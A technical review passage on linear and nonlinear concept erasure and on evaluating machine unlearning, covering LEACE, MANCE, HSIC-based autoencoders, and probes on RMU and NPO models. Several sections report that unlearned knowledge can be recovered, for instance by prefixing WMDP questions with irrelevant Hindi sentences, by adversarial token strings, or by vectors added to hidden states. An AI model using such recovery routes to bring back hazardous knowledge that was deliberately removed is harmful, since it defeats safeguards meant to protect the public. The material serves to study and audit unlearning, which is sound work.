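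The proof covers only probes that output one of two fixed probabilities, and LEACE does not guarantee that such probes fail. In the example, a classifier that outputs yes when x1 + x2 is greater than 1 does so only for (1, 1). The label is always +1 when the output is yes, and is +1 with probability one third when the output is no. On average, the output carries 0.31 bits of information about the label, even though the hidden states linearly guard it. Ravfogel and colleagues also give a version of the result based on accuracy. If the two classes are equally common and no linear classifier beats chance by more than ε, the shares of yes outputs in the two classes differ by at most 2ε. In the example, ε is 0.25 and the shares are 50% and 0%, so the difference equals the bound.

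With more than two answers, protection can fail completely. For example, a classifier with four answers can have the weight vectors α(1, 1), α(−1, 1), α(−1, −1) and α(1, −1), where α is a positive constant. At the hidden state (1, 1), the scores are 2α, 0, −2α and 0. With α = 3, softmax gives the first answer a probability of 99.5%. Each of the other three hidden states gives a different answer the same probability, so the most likely answer identifies the hidden state and therefore the label. The general theorem is that if straight boundaries divide the space into regions that each contain a single label, some classifier with enough answers reveals almost the whole label.

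A language model's output layer chooses among far more than four answers, so erasing a label from the final hidden state does not guarantee that the label can't be inferred from the model's choice of words. But the theorem proves only that some set of output weights would reveal the label, and a given model may not have those weights.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested how easily training could find classifiers whose answers leak gender. They used R-LACE to remove gender from BERT's hidden states for the biographies, after which linear classifiers beat the majority guess by no more than 2%. They then trained two classifiers together, with the second predicting gender from the first one's answers. When the first classifier had two possible answers, the pair recovered some gender information, but less than the original hidden states contained. Ordinary classifiers trained to tell two professions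 apart leaked much less. With four to eight answers, the pair recovered gender almost completely. Since the answers work like the hidden units of a small neural network, the experiment is in effect a test with a nonlinear probe, and it provides little evidence about classifiers that haven't been trained to leak.

### Hidden overall, readable within a group

LEACE equalises the means of the erased label's classes over the whole population, but the means can still differ within a smaller group. Someone who knows something else about a text may be able to narrow the population down to such a group. He et al. call the label information that remains readable within the group conditional leakage.

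Suppose half the people in a collection of biographies are women, that 80% of the men and 20% of the women are surgeons, and that the rest are nurses. After a researcher erases gender, some linear score still separates the professions by one point within each gender. Equal means for men and women then force an offset between the genders:

| Average score | Nurses | Surgeons | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
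| Women | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Men | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Men and women have the same average score over the whole collection, but within each profession men score 0.6 lower. The offset also makes the score worse at separating surgeons from nurses, since male surgeons now score only 0.4 above female nurses.

The offset follows from an identity for covariances. With x for the hidden state and z for gender,

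Cov(x, z) = (average covariance within each profession) + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀),

where q is the share of surgeons, ρ₁ and ρ₀ are the shares of men among surgeons and nurses, and μ₁ and μ₀ are the mean hidden states of the two professions. Linear guardedness makes the left side zero. If gender and profession are associated and the professions still have different means, the last term is not zero, so the covariance within the professions has to cancel it. An eraser that hides gender from linear probes overall must therefore either remove the linear signal for profession or leave gender linearly readable within at least one profession. If the hidden states reflect gender only through profession, LEACE removes the profession signal.

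Even an eraser that defeats every probe, linear or not, can leave a hidden state that reveals the erased concept when combined with other information. Let w and z be independent, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the hidden state after erasure be the single number w·z. This number is +1 half the time whatever z is, so no probe can predict z from it better than chance. But anyone who knows w can recover z by multiplying the hidden state by w.

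He and colleagues measured the effect on image embeddings, the lists of numbers an image model computes for a picture. They used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. After LEACE, a linear probe for the tube had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the data used for fitting. A new attacker who saw only the erased embeddings reached 0.804, less than the 0.886 that anyone could get from the diagnosis alone. An auditor could take either result to mean that the embeddings disclosed nothing extra.

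Within each diagnosis, however, a linear attacker who knew the diagnosis reached 0.606. Part of this leakage comes from estimation error, because LEACE was fitted on other images. When He and colleagues fitted it on the released embeddings, the attacker still reached 0.564 among images with one diagnosis and 0.530 among those with the other, only slightly above chance. Without estimation error, the theorem guarantees that some linear leakage remains, but not that it is large.

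TC-LEACE, an alternative to LEACE, removes the covariance within each diagnosis and leaves the covariance that the diagnosis explains. The AUROC of a linear probe for collapsed lung was 0.907 before any edit, 0.731 after LEACE and 0.865 after TC-LEACE. However, TC-LEACE does not guarantee linear guardedness over the whole population. On weakly associated facial attributes, its advantage over LEACE was small.

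For unlearning, the known group could be the questions about one subject. Erasing an answer's category across all questions would not guarantee that a probe fails on that subject, so an audit would need to test each subject separately.

### Information the output layer ignores

Reisizadeh and colleagues prove a theorem about the gap between what a model outputs and what its last hidden state contains. Let S be the meaning of the correct answer, R the last hidden state, and O the token the model writes next after reading a context C. They choose a direction v of length 1 and write

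R = r₀ + (μ_S + ζ)v + ξ.

Here r₀ is the average hidden state, μ_S is the average position along v for answer S, ζ is the remaining variation along v, and ξ is everything perpendicular to v.

The output layer may respond very little to v. Moving the hidden state one unit along v changes each token's score by some amount. If all the scores rise by the same λ, softmax produces the same probabilities as before. A direction is ε-insensitive when, for some λ, every score changes by λ to within ε. For such a direction, the theorem gives two bounds:

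I(S; R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ_S)/τ²)

I(S; O | C) ≤ ε² Var(μ_S)

Here I is mutual information, τ² is the variance of ζ, and N(μ_S) is the entropy power of μ_S, the variance of a Gaussian with the same entropy. By the first bound, the hidden state contains a lot of information about the answer when different answers lie far apart along v compared with the noise. By the second, the output reveals little about the answer, given the context, when the output layer is insensitive to v.

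For instance, suppose the positions μ_S follow a bell curve with variance 1, the noise has variance 0.01 and ε is 0.01. The hidden state then contains at least 2.3 nats (3.3 bits) of information about the answer, while the output contains at most 0.0001 nats. Making ε smaller lowers the second bound without affecting the first.

The second bound comes from comparing two answers whose positions differ by D. Apart from a constant shift, which softmax ignores, their scores differ by at most εD, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their output distributions (a measure of how different they are) is at most ½ε²D². Averaging over pairs of answers gives the bound, because the average of D² is twice the variance of μ_S.

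The theorem relies on strong assumptions. It takes ζ to be Gaussian noise and both ζ and ξ to be independent of the context and the answer, so all information about the answer lies along the single direction v. In a real model, other directions probably also carry some of it, and the output layer may well respond to them, so the second bound does not limit what a real model reveals.

The noise does not fit the paper's definition of the hidden state R as a fixed function of the context C. Under that definition, R varies along v only because contexts differ, so the variation cannot be independent of the context. The quantity in the second bound is then always zero, even if the model answers every question correctly, because the output adds no information about the correct answer once the context is known. Within the theorem's idealised model, the same proof works without conditioning on C and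 gives a bound on I(S; O), which is closer to what leakage normally means.

The first bound is also uninformative in many cases of interest. If there are finitely many possible answers, such as twelve cities, μ_S takes finitely many values and its entropy power is zero, so the bound guarantees only that the information is at least zero. The theorem also assumes that an insensitive direction exists. LLaMA2-7B's output layer has far more rows than columns, and a matrix of that shape usually has no direction with ε exactly zero, though it may have directions with small ε.

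A much simpler case supports the conclusion without these assumptions. If the output layer multiplies one coordinate of the hidden state by zero, that coordinate can hold any answer without affecting the output. This example shows only that such a situation is possible. Reisizadeh and colleagues rely on experiments with probes to claim that NPO and other methods produce it.

### What perfect erasure must cost

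The gaps so far suggest aiming for a stronger guarantee, under which the erased hidden state x′ has no mutual information with the label z and no probe of any kind can succeed. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, studied how much of the original hidden state x can survive this. They proved that

I(x′; x) ≤ H(x | z),

where H(x | z) is the uncertainty that remains about the hidden state once we know its label.

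The proof is short. The eraser takes the hidden state x but not the label z as input, so x′ depends on z only through x, and I(x′; x) equals the information x′ contains about x and z together. This is the sum of I(x′; z), which is zero, and I(x′; x | z), which is at most H(x | z). Erasure therefore removes at least H(x) − H(x | z) bits, which is exactly the information x contained about z.

In the x1·x2 example, the hidden state has 2 bits and the label accounts for one of them. An eraser that keeps x1 and discards x2 reaches the limit of H(x | z) = 1 bit. Since x1 is independent of the product, no probe can predict the label from it better than chance. (Someone who knew x2 could still recover the label, which is the conditional leakage described above.) Any method that keeps more than H(x | z) bits must leak at least the excess as information about the label.

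Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also construct an eraser that reaches the limit when the hidden states of the different classes have the same set of probabilities, possibly in a different order. It maps each class one-to-one onto a common set of outputs. On artificial three-dimensional data of this kind, it kept as much information as the limit allows, while INLP and LEACE kept much of the information but left the label predictable. The proof assumes a finite number of possible hidden states and no overlap between the classes. With real embeddings, they had to estimate the distributions from samples, which is hard in thousands of dimensions.

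Keeping information in this sense does not necessarily keep a model useful. If all hidden states within each class are equally likely, the eraser may pair them with outputs at random. Someone with the table of pairs and the label could reverse the mapping, but the next layer of a language model was trained on the original hidden states and would probably not process the new ones correctly.

How much erasure harms a task depends on how closely the task is related to the erased label. The same argument shows that the erased hidden state can have at most H(y | z) bits of information about a task label y. In the nurse and surgeon example, profession has 1 bit of uncertainty, of which 0.72 remain once we know a person's gender, so perfect erasure of gender loses at least 0.28 bits about profession. A classifier that uses the erased states must also label the same share of men and women as surgeons,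 although the true shares are 80% and 20%, so at least 30% of its predictions are wrong. If all surgeons were men and all nurses were women, the erased states could reveal nothing about profession.

Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, argue from such cases that zero information is the wrong goal. In their example, a language uses the verb "go" only in the singular and "walk" only in the plural. Even if a projection removed exactly the direction that encodes grammatical number, the choice of verb would still reveal the number. Removing all the information would require deleting the verb as well. They propose measuring the remaining information under an artificial distribution in which the part of the hidden state that encodes the concept varies independently of the rest. In their experiments, removing the single direction that LEACE finds for verb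 number erased most of the information about it by this measure.

The problem is more serious for facts, because a question usually determines its answer. Telling apart the 48 people in Kaleem's forget set takes 5.6 bits. If four of them came from each of the twelve cities, hidden states that revealed nothing about the city could contain at most 2 bits about which person a prompt concerns, so the model would have to confuse these people with one another to forget where they were born.

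A model that had never learned the birthplaces would also fail this standard. Its hidden states distinguish the 48 names, and each name determines a city, so the mutual information between hidden state and city is at its maximum. The lower bound of Reisizadeh and colleagues has the same weakness, since I(S; R) can be large whether a model still knows the answer or only recognises the question. Telling these cases apart depends on how researchers train the probe and which baseline they use, and no theorem covers those choices.

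## What probes find in erased and unlearned models

Researchers can check an edit by training new probes on the resulting hidden states. They have done this after using linear erasers to remove attributes such as gender, and after applying unlearning methods such as NPO and RMU to language models. In both settings, some probe designs have recovered information when others recovered none.

### Nonlinear probes after linear erasure

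LEACE gives every class the same mean hidden state, but the classes can still differ in other ways. Suppose that after erasure one coordinate is normally distributed with mean 0 in each of two equally common classes, with a standard deviation of 1 in the first class and 3 in the second. A linear probe trained with cross-entropy gives this coordinate no weight and scores 50%. A nonlinear probe can learn that values far from 0 usually belong to the second class. The best rule assigns values more than 1.57 from 0 to the second class and is right 74% of the time. With ten independent coordinates like this, the best rule applies a threshold to the sum of their squares and is right 99% of the time.

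Real hidden states also retain such traces. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) ran a nonlinear eraser on hidden states that INLP or LEACE had already edited. Probes trained after this second step were consistently worse at recovering the attribute than probes trained before it, so the linear methods must have left some information behind. The full evaluation covered 119 settings, including three concepts in each of 13 language models and 40 attributes of celebrity photographs.

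### Erasers that match whole distributions

To defeat nonlinear probes, an eraser has to make the entire distribution of hidden states the same in every class. KRaM (Basu Roy Chowdhury et al., 2023) trains a small neural network to spread out the hidden states that share a label, so that they no longer form a recognisable group. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) object that KRaM and a related method learn functions that training makes nearly non-invertible but that remain invertible. An invertible function destroys no information, because the original hidden state can be computed from the edited one, so a strong enough probe could still recover the label.

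Their own method, LEOPARD, uses an orthogonal projection, which nobody can undo. Training looks for the r-dimensional subspace in which the classes are most alike, as measured by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = (average similarity within class 1) + (average similarity within class 2) − 2 · (average similarity between the classes).

The similarity of two points x and y is exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2σ²)), where σ sets the distance at which points stop counting as similar. Computed over the full distributions, MMD is zero only if the two classes have the same distribution.

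LEOPARD with r = 1 can erase a label that LEACE cannot, as the example with the label x1·x2 shows. LEACE leaves those hidden states unchanged because the class means are already equal. Projecting them onto the diagonal direction (1, 1) puts one class at ±1.41 and the other at 0, which gives a squared MMD of 0.77 with σ = 1. Projecting them onto the first coordinate instead puts half of each class at 1 and half at −1, so the MMD is 0 and no probe can recover the label.

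The researcher chooses r, and a smaller r removes more of the attribute but also more of everything else. Saillenfest and Lemberger argue that the projection preserves distances between hidden states, but this is strictly true only for differences within the retained subspace, so the distortion grows as r falls. Their training also does not guarantee that the class means are exactly equal, so they offer a version that first applies an orthogonal form of LEACE.

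Obliviator computes many nonlinear features of each hidden state and repeatedly removes the directions in that feature space that best predict the attribute. Avitan and colleagues point out that Obliviator's output may have fewer or more dimensions than the original hidden state. Researchers can still train probes on the output, but the next layer of a language model cannot take it as input.

### An autoencoder with a guarantee

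Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train an encoder e that turns a hidden state x into an erased version z = e(x), and a decoder d that tries to rebuild x from z and the attribute label c. They minimise

average of ‖x − d(z, c)‖² + λ · HSIC(z, c).

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures the covariance between the label c and a very large family of nonlinear functions of z, whereas LEACE only sets the covariance between c and the coordinates of z to zero. For suitable families, HSIC is zero exactly when z and c are independent. The decoder receives c separately, so the encoder can leave it out of z without making the reconstruction worse.

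Simai and colleagues prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and z is independent of c, then

I(x; z) = H(x | c).

This equals the upper limit that Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues derived for perfect erasure, so z keeps as much information as possible. The proof uses both conditions. Because z is independent of the label, whatever it contains about x is information beyond the label. Because reconstruction is perfect, z and the label together determine x.

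The theorem does not guarantee that the remaining information is useful. Take the earlier example, in which 80% of the men and 20% of the women are surgeons and the rest are nurses, and suppose the hidden state contains only gender and profession. An encoder could output z = 1 for male surgeons and female nurses, and z = 0 for everyone else. This meets both conditions, because z is 1 for 80% of the men and 80% of the women, so it reveals nothing about gender, and the decoder can work out the profession from z and the gender. But half of the people with each output are surgeons, so a classifier that sees only z can do no better than guess the profession.

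Real encoders may avoid such solutions, and early results are good. Simai and colleagues report that, on BERT's hidden states for the biographies, their method kept profession more predictable than Obliviator did at the same level of gender leakage, even when Obliviator used the profession labels and theirs did not. They note that the theorem covers only ideal conditions, which training on finite data may not reach.

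The decoder may also solve the problem of dimensions. If it receives the same label for every input, it returns a vector of the original size that depends only on z, so the vector contains no information about the attribute if z contains none.

### Keeping the edit close to ordinary hidden states

Avitan and colleagues start from a different concern. Ordinary text produces hidden states in only a small part of the space, and an edit that moves a hidden state out of that region may damage other information. MANCE repeats three steps:

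1. Train a small neural network to predict the attribute from the current hidden states, and find the direction in which its prediction changes fastest for each hidden state. To save time, the method retrains this probe only every eight rounds.
2. Find the nearest unedited hidden states and the main directions in which they differ from one another. Keep only the part of the probe's direction that lies along these, with more weight on directions that vary more.
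3. Remove part of the hidden state's component along the resulting direction. The move may not exceed a fraction ε of the average distance to the neighbours.

For instance, if the neighbours are 10 units away on average, ε is 0.1, and the component is 4 units long, MANCE can move the hidden state by 1 unit, which removes a quarter of the component.

The strongest version, MANCE++, first runs LEACE and then projects out the two directions in which the classes' covariances differ most. In the example with ten coordinates of unequal spread, this projection would lower the best probe's accuracy only from 99% to 98%, so most of the erasure would have to come from the repeated rounds. Avitan and colleagues report that MANCE++ leaked less than Obliviator for the same permitted loss of accuracy on other concepts. But it has no theoretical guarantee, and because it works by defeating a series of neural-network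 probes, a probe of another type might still succeed.

The papers introducing these methods compare leakage at equal damage to other information, which is fair because deleting everything would remove all leakage. Better methods can reduce the damage but cannot eliminate it when the task and the attribute are correlated. Nonlinear erasers also need a label for each hidden state they train on, so they do not solve the problem of finding a suitable label for facts.

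### Linear probes on RMU

Most unlearning methods for language models do not use labels, and RMU was one of the first that researchers examined with probes. When Li and colleagues introduced WMDP in 2024, they trained linear probes on an RMU model's intermediate layers to answer the benchmark's multiple-choice questions, with little success.

Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, repeated the test while studying how models unlearned with eight methods respond to unusual prompts. They probed Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, after unlearning with RMU or with ELM, the method from *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*. The original model answered 66.5% of WMDP's biology questions correctly, and both unlearned models scored about 30%.

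Putting a few irrelevant sentences of Hindi before each question raised the ELM model's accuracy to 57.3%, and linear probes on its hidden states also became much more accurate. The RMU model stayed at about 31%, and linear probes still recovered no meaningful information from it. An auditor who used only the original wording would have reached the same conclusion about both models and been wrong about ELM.

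The RMU model did slightly better than chance, choosing the right letter for 30.2% of the 1,273 questions, about four standard errors above 25%. It began its answer with a valid letter on 37% of the questions and was right on 39% of those. On the rest, its highest-scoring letter was right 25% of the time. RMU may have disrupted the model less on some questions than on others, or the questions that drew a valid letter may have been easier to guess.

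### Generative probes on the same methods

Reisizadeh and colleagues tested several unlearning methods, including RMU, with generative probes before proposing training against such probes. They trained each probe for up to 50 passes over its share of the forget-set answers, stopping early if it did not improve for three passes.

| Benchmark | Model | Methods probed | Measure of leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
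| TOFU | LLaMA-3.2, 1 billion weights | NPO, SimNPO, RMU | Does the answer entail the correct one? |
| MUSE, news | LLaMA2-7B | NPO, SimNPO, SAM and two others | Overlap with the article or with keywords |
| WMDP, biology | Zephyr-7B | NPO, SimNPO, RMU and one other | Grade from a language model acting as judge |

For WMDP, Reisizadeh and colleagues dropped the wrong options and turned each question into an open one. On all three benchmarks, the probes at some layers recovered more than the models revealed in their own answers. RMU looked best on WMDP's multiple-choice questions, with 31.2% accuracy against 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO, but with generative probes it leaked substantially more than the other two. The researchers suggest that linear probes can miss knowledge that remains.

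On MUSE, Reisizadeh and colleagues describe verbatim recall in the models' own output as near zero for all methods, but their table lists 13.9 for SimNPO and 22.5 for GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. The MUSE forget data consist of only 100 articles and 100 questions, so a 20% split leaves about 20 of each for testing.

### The gap is not about nonlinearity

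The generative probe is itself linear at every step, just like a multiple-choice probe, so nonlinearity in the probe can't explain the difference.

The task probably explains part of it, as Reisizadeh and colleagues argue, because RMU may disrupt the model's comparison of the four options but leave enough information to write an answer.

The generative probe also has about 8,000 times as many weights as a linear probe for four letters, which has about 16,000 in a model with 4,096 dimensions. Training the generative probe amounts to fine-tuning the model's output layer on most of the forget set, so the probe has far more capacity to learn what the answers look like.

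The language model also helps the generative probe by computing a new hidden state after each token the probe writes, so the full procedure is nonlinear even though each prediction is linear. If the probe gets the start of a technical term right, the model's knowledge of spelling may supply the rest.

The scoring differs too. Guessing gives 25% on a four-option question, but it is unknown what grade a judge would give a fluent answer from an uninformed model. A fairer comparison would score both probes on the same questions, for example by checking which of the four options the generative probe assigns the highest probability.

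The most important missing comparison is with a model that was never trained on the forget set. Reisizadeh and colleagues compare each probe with the unlearned model's own output layer, which was not trained on the answers the way the probe was. For TOFU and MUSE, a model trained only on the retain set would be a suitable control. If a generative probe scored nearly as high on that model as on the unlearned one, most of the apparent leakage would come from the probe's training data. A much lower score on the control would show that the knowledge had survived unlearning.

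### Measuring information before and after unlearning

Goel and colleagues do include such a control, though their probes test only whether a passage belongs to the forget set. They want to separate the information that unlearning removed from the information that survived it. Let Y be forget-set membership, B the hidden state of the original model and U that of the unlearned model. Information about Y in B has two parts:

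I(Y; B) = (information only in B) + (information shared by B and U).

They call the first part unlearned knowledge and the second residual knowledge. This split comes from a theory called partial information decomposition.

To estimate the shared part, they train one linear probe on B and another on U, both at the last layer, with a penalty when the probes' predictions differ. If both probes can make the same accurate predictions, both hidden states contain the information. The estimate is a lower bound, because better probes might detect more shared information. The table gives their results in bits for TOFU on an eight-billion-weight Llama model, with the sum of the two parts added.

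| Method | Forget quality | Unlearned knowledge | Residual knowledge | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| GradDiff | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 1.00 | – | 0.002 | – |

The retrained model, which served as the control, had almost no residual knowledge, as expected. The ranking was the same on the other two models, one Gemma and one Qwen. SimNPO and RMU had nearly the same forget quality, which measures outputs, but they differed in residual knowledge.

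The sizes of the estimates are less reliable than their order. By the equation above, the two parts should add up to the information in the original model, which does not depend on the unlearning method, but the sums range from 0.63 to 0.89 bits. The estimates of I(Y; B) must have varied between methods, because an error in estimating the shared part would change the other part by the same amount in the opposite direction and leave the sum unchanged.

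RMU's low score is also surprising, because its loss pushes the model's activations on forget-set text towards a single random vector. This should make forget-set passages easier to recognise, which would raise the information shared with the original model. The effect may have faded by the last layer, where Goel and colleagues trained these probes.

Residual knowledge correlated more strongly with the success of two attacks, fine-tuning and an edit to the hidden states, than a standard membership inference test did. Across the three model families, the correlations ranged from 0.45 to 0.71 for residual knowledge and from 0.24 to 0.51 for the membership inference test.

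Goel and colleagues also use the two probes to decide when a model should abstain from answering. If the probes give probabilities p₁ and p₂ that a question concerns the forget set, the risk score is ½(p₁ + p₂)(1 − |p₁ − p₂|). For one question, probabilities of 0.92 and 0.85 gave a score of 0.82, so the system would abstain. For another, 0.95 and 0.17 gave 0.12, so it would answer. Abstaining raised RMU's forget quality from 0.72 to 0.83. However, the first probe reads the original model's hidden state, so anyone using this safeguard must keep running the model that contains the data they meant to delete.

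### Comparing hidden states without training a probe

Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) test for knowledge without training anything, so their method cannot learn the answers from its own training data. In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, they ask a model about a concept, ask again with the identifying names replaced, and subtract the second hidden state from the first. They expect these differences to point the same way when the model knows the concept and to scatter when it doesn't. To measure this, they divide the questions into ten batches, scale each batch's average difference to length 1, and compute the mean squared distance between the ten resulting vectors. This distance is 0 if all ten are identical and 2 if they are perpendicular to one another.

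They compared 96 questions about Harry Potter with 100 questions about TOFU's invented authors on ten models that had never been trained on TOFU. The measure was higher for the invented authors on every model, by 1.2 on average. They chose the layer with the largest gap for each measure, which tends to inflate the gap, but a fixed layer at 80% of the model's depth also separated the two sets.

The test sets differ in more than whether the model knows them. The Harry Potter questions all concern one fictional world, so replacing names changes the same few words repeatedly, which could partly explain why the differences align. TOFU has 20 questions per author, so 100 questions involve at least five authors. Peleg and colleagues repeated the comparison with Star Wars, but that also has a recurring cast. Questions about one newly invented world would be a better control.

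Peleg and colleagues then measured models trained to unlearn Harry Potter, Star Wars or Shakespeare. Gradient ascent on an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model reduced the overlap between its answers and the correct ones to zero, but the measure hardly changed. RMU changed it more but did not eliminate the pattern. They take this as evidence that gradient ascent suppresses knowledge without deleting it. But part of the remaining pattern may reflect the names, since a model can tell "Harry Potter" from a substitute without knowing any of the plot.

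Greater scatter does not always mean better protection. Across 44 or 45 unlearned models, those with more scatter by this measure tended to recover less knowledge when the prompt supplied related material (a correlation of −0.51). But models with more spread by related measures tended to be more vulnerable to attacks that search for an adversarial string of tokens (0.45) or add a vector to the hidden states (0.48).

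### What a successful or failed probe can show

A probe's error rate puts a lower limit on the information in the hidden states. If a probe predicts a two-valued label Y from a hidden state Z with error rate e, then

I(Y; Z) ≥ H(Y) − h(e), where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

For two equally common classes, a probe's error rate of 10% means that Z contains at least 0.53 bits about the label. At 40% the minimum is 0.03 bits, and at 50% it is zero. A probe at chance therefore puts no upper limit on the information, and another probe may still find it. Goel and colleagues cite a looser form of this inequality, whose lower bound is never above zero for two-valued labels, but the form used here supports their conclusion that an accurate probe shows that information remains.

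The limit holds for the true error rate on new data, so an auditor has to measure accuracy on held-out questions. Accuracy on the training data is almost useless, because a linear probe in 4,096 dimensions can usually fit any labelling of 400 hidden states perfectly, including a random one. The test questions also have to concern different facts from the training questions, as in Kaleem's split by person. An auditor can check the split by giving each person a random city and training the probe again. If the probe still beats chance on the test set, it has memorised which city goes with which name, and the split is faulty.

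If a probe is accurate on facts it wasn't trained on, the hidden states help to predict the answers, but the model may not have learned the facts. The wording of a question may give the answer away, or the answers may follow a pattern that the probe learned. Comparison with a model that never saw the forget set controls for both. No such model exists for WMDP, so a researcher could instead train a probe on the words of the questions alone, without the language model, and measure its accuracy.

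When a probe fails on an unlearned model, the most useful control is to run the same probe on the original model. If it finds little there too, its failure on the unlearned model is uninformative. The test set also needs to be large enough to tell weak knowledge from guessing. With 80 four-option questions, random guessing can score up to about 33% by luck, so a probe that scores 30% could have found no remaining knowledge or a modest amount.

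Trying more probes, layers and prompts makes a failure to find the knowledge more convincing, but it also makes false alarms more likely. If an auditor tries three types of probe at each of 32 layers, and each of the 96 tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about five will appear to find knowledge that the model doesn't have. The auditor can avoid this by choosing the best probe and layer on one set of questions and scoring that probe on a separate set.

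## What later layers do after an erasure

An eraser such as LEACE edits the hidden states at one layer, and later layers compute from the edited states. A probe at the edited layer doesn't measure what those later layers do, so researchers have checked whether the erased property becomes decodable again at later layers and whether the model's predictions change.

### How an erased property returns

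In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to remove each word's part of speech from one of BERT's 12 layers, let the remaining layers run as usual, and trained a new probe at each of them. These later probes were only 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate than on the unedited model when the erasure was at any of the first seven layers, but 17 to 46 points less accurate when it was in the upper part of the network.

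The pattern reversed when BERT had to guess a hidden word. After an erasure at the second layer, later probes reached only 33% to 42% accuracy, not far above the 32% from always guessing the most common category. This is probably because any layer that can still identify a visible word can work out its part of speech. For example, "the" is almost always a determiner. For a hidden word, the model has only the context.

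Later layers can recover a property from nonlinear traces, as the two ReLU units did with the label x1·x2. They can also recover it from other tokens, because every layer has an attention step that copies information from one token's hidden state to another's. If a researcher erases a person's birth city only at the last token of a prompt, the next layer may recover it from the tokens of the person's name. Elazar and colleagues did not edit the special tokens that BERT adds to each text, so later layers could still use information from them.

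*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) treats the recovery in BERT as possible evidence against purely linear encoding, on the grounds that INLP removes everything that predicts the property linearly. But later layers may have recovered the property from the unedited tokens. Elazar and colleagues also stopped INLP once its classifier's accuracy came within one point of always guessing the majority class, so a weak linear signal may have survived.

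Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) found in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* that LEACE does not prevent recovery either. Their model estimates a galaxy's redshift, an indicator of its distance, from images and brightness measurements. They erased the galaxy's spatial extent (how spread out its light is) after the first of 12 layers. The R² of a linear probe (the share of the variation it explains) fell from 0.903 to 0, but after the next layer's attention step it was 0.909, compared with 0.912 in the unedited model.

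The probe at the first layer used the average of the hidden states over all tokens, which may explain why the property became readable again so quickly. Suppose that for each unit of spatial extent, a coordinate rises by 1 at one token and falls by 1 at another. The average does not change, so a probe on it cannot detect the property. An attention step that gives the two tokens weights of 0.75 and 0.25 produces a value that changes by 0.5 per unit, which makes the property readable again.

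Later layers only partly recovered the erased redshift information. At the end of the network, the R² of a linear probe for redshift was 0.054 lower than without the edit, while a control eraser fitted on shuffled labels lowered it by only 0.011.

### Concept scrubbing

Concept scrubbing, which the *LEACE* paper introduced, deals with recovery by erasing the property at every layer. The order matters, because an edit at one layer changes the hidden states at all later ones. An eraser fitted on the unedited model's layer 10 may therefore fail once the researcher has also edited layers 1 to 9. Scrubbing fits the erasers in sequence:

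1. Compute the hidden states that enter the first layer, and fit LEACE on them.
2. Apply the eraser, and run the layer on the edited hidden states.
3. Fit a new LEACE on the hidden states that enter the next layer, and continue to the end of the model.

INLP cannot do this because it removes so many dimensions that erasing at several layers reduces the output to gibberish.

Belrose and colleagues scrubbed part of speech from seven language models. They fitted the erasers on about 4.2 million tokens, which a separate program had labelled, and evaluated the models on another 4.2 million. The table gives the prediction loss in bits per byte, so lower is better. The random control removes as many dimensions at each layer as the erasers do, but chooses them at random. SAL is an older linear eraser that does not adjust for correlations between coordinates.

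| Model | Unedited | Random control | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
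| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Erasing part-of-speech information raised LLaMA 7B's loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, so the typical probability it gave the correct next byte fell from 62% to 30%. Random erasure had almost no effect. Belrose and colleagues see this as strong evidence that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information.

The models probably rely on part-of-speech information, but the size of the effect is harder to interpret. After scrubbing, three of the four Pythia models predicted text worse than a baseline that uses only token frequencies. A model that lacked only part of speech should still be able to use the context in other ways, so some of the drop in performance probably comes from later layers receiving hidden states unlike any in training.

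The results with SAL show the same problem. SAL also makes part of speech linearly undecodable, but it did far more damage than LEACE, so the extra damage must come from losing something else. Belrose and colleagues note that SAL alone would have led them to overestimate the importance of part of speech. Results with LEACE may overestimate it too, though by less.

The random control may also be too lenient, because random directions usually contain much less of the hidden states' variation than the directions that separate nouns from verbs. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026), which applies LEACE to BERT one layer at a time, uses random erasures matched in energy to the real ones. A similar control would make the scrubbing results easier to interpret.

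### Amnesic probing

Amnesic probing removes a property and measures how much worse the model does at its ordinary task. Elazar and colleagues added two controls. One removes the same number of random directions, to check that the damage is specific to the property. The other gives the model the correct labels as extra inputs and retrains its output layer. If performance recovers, the missing property can account for the damage.

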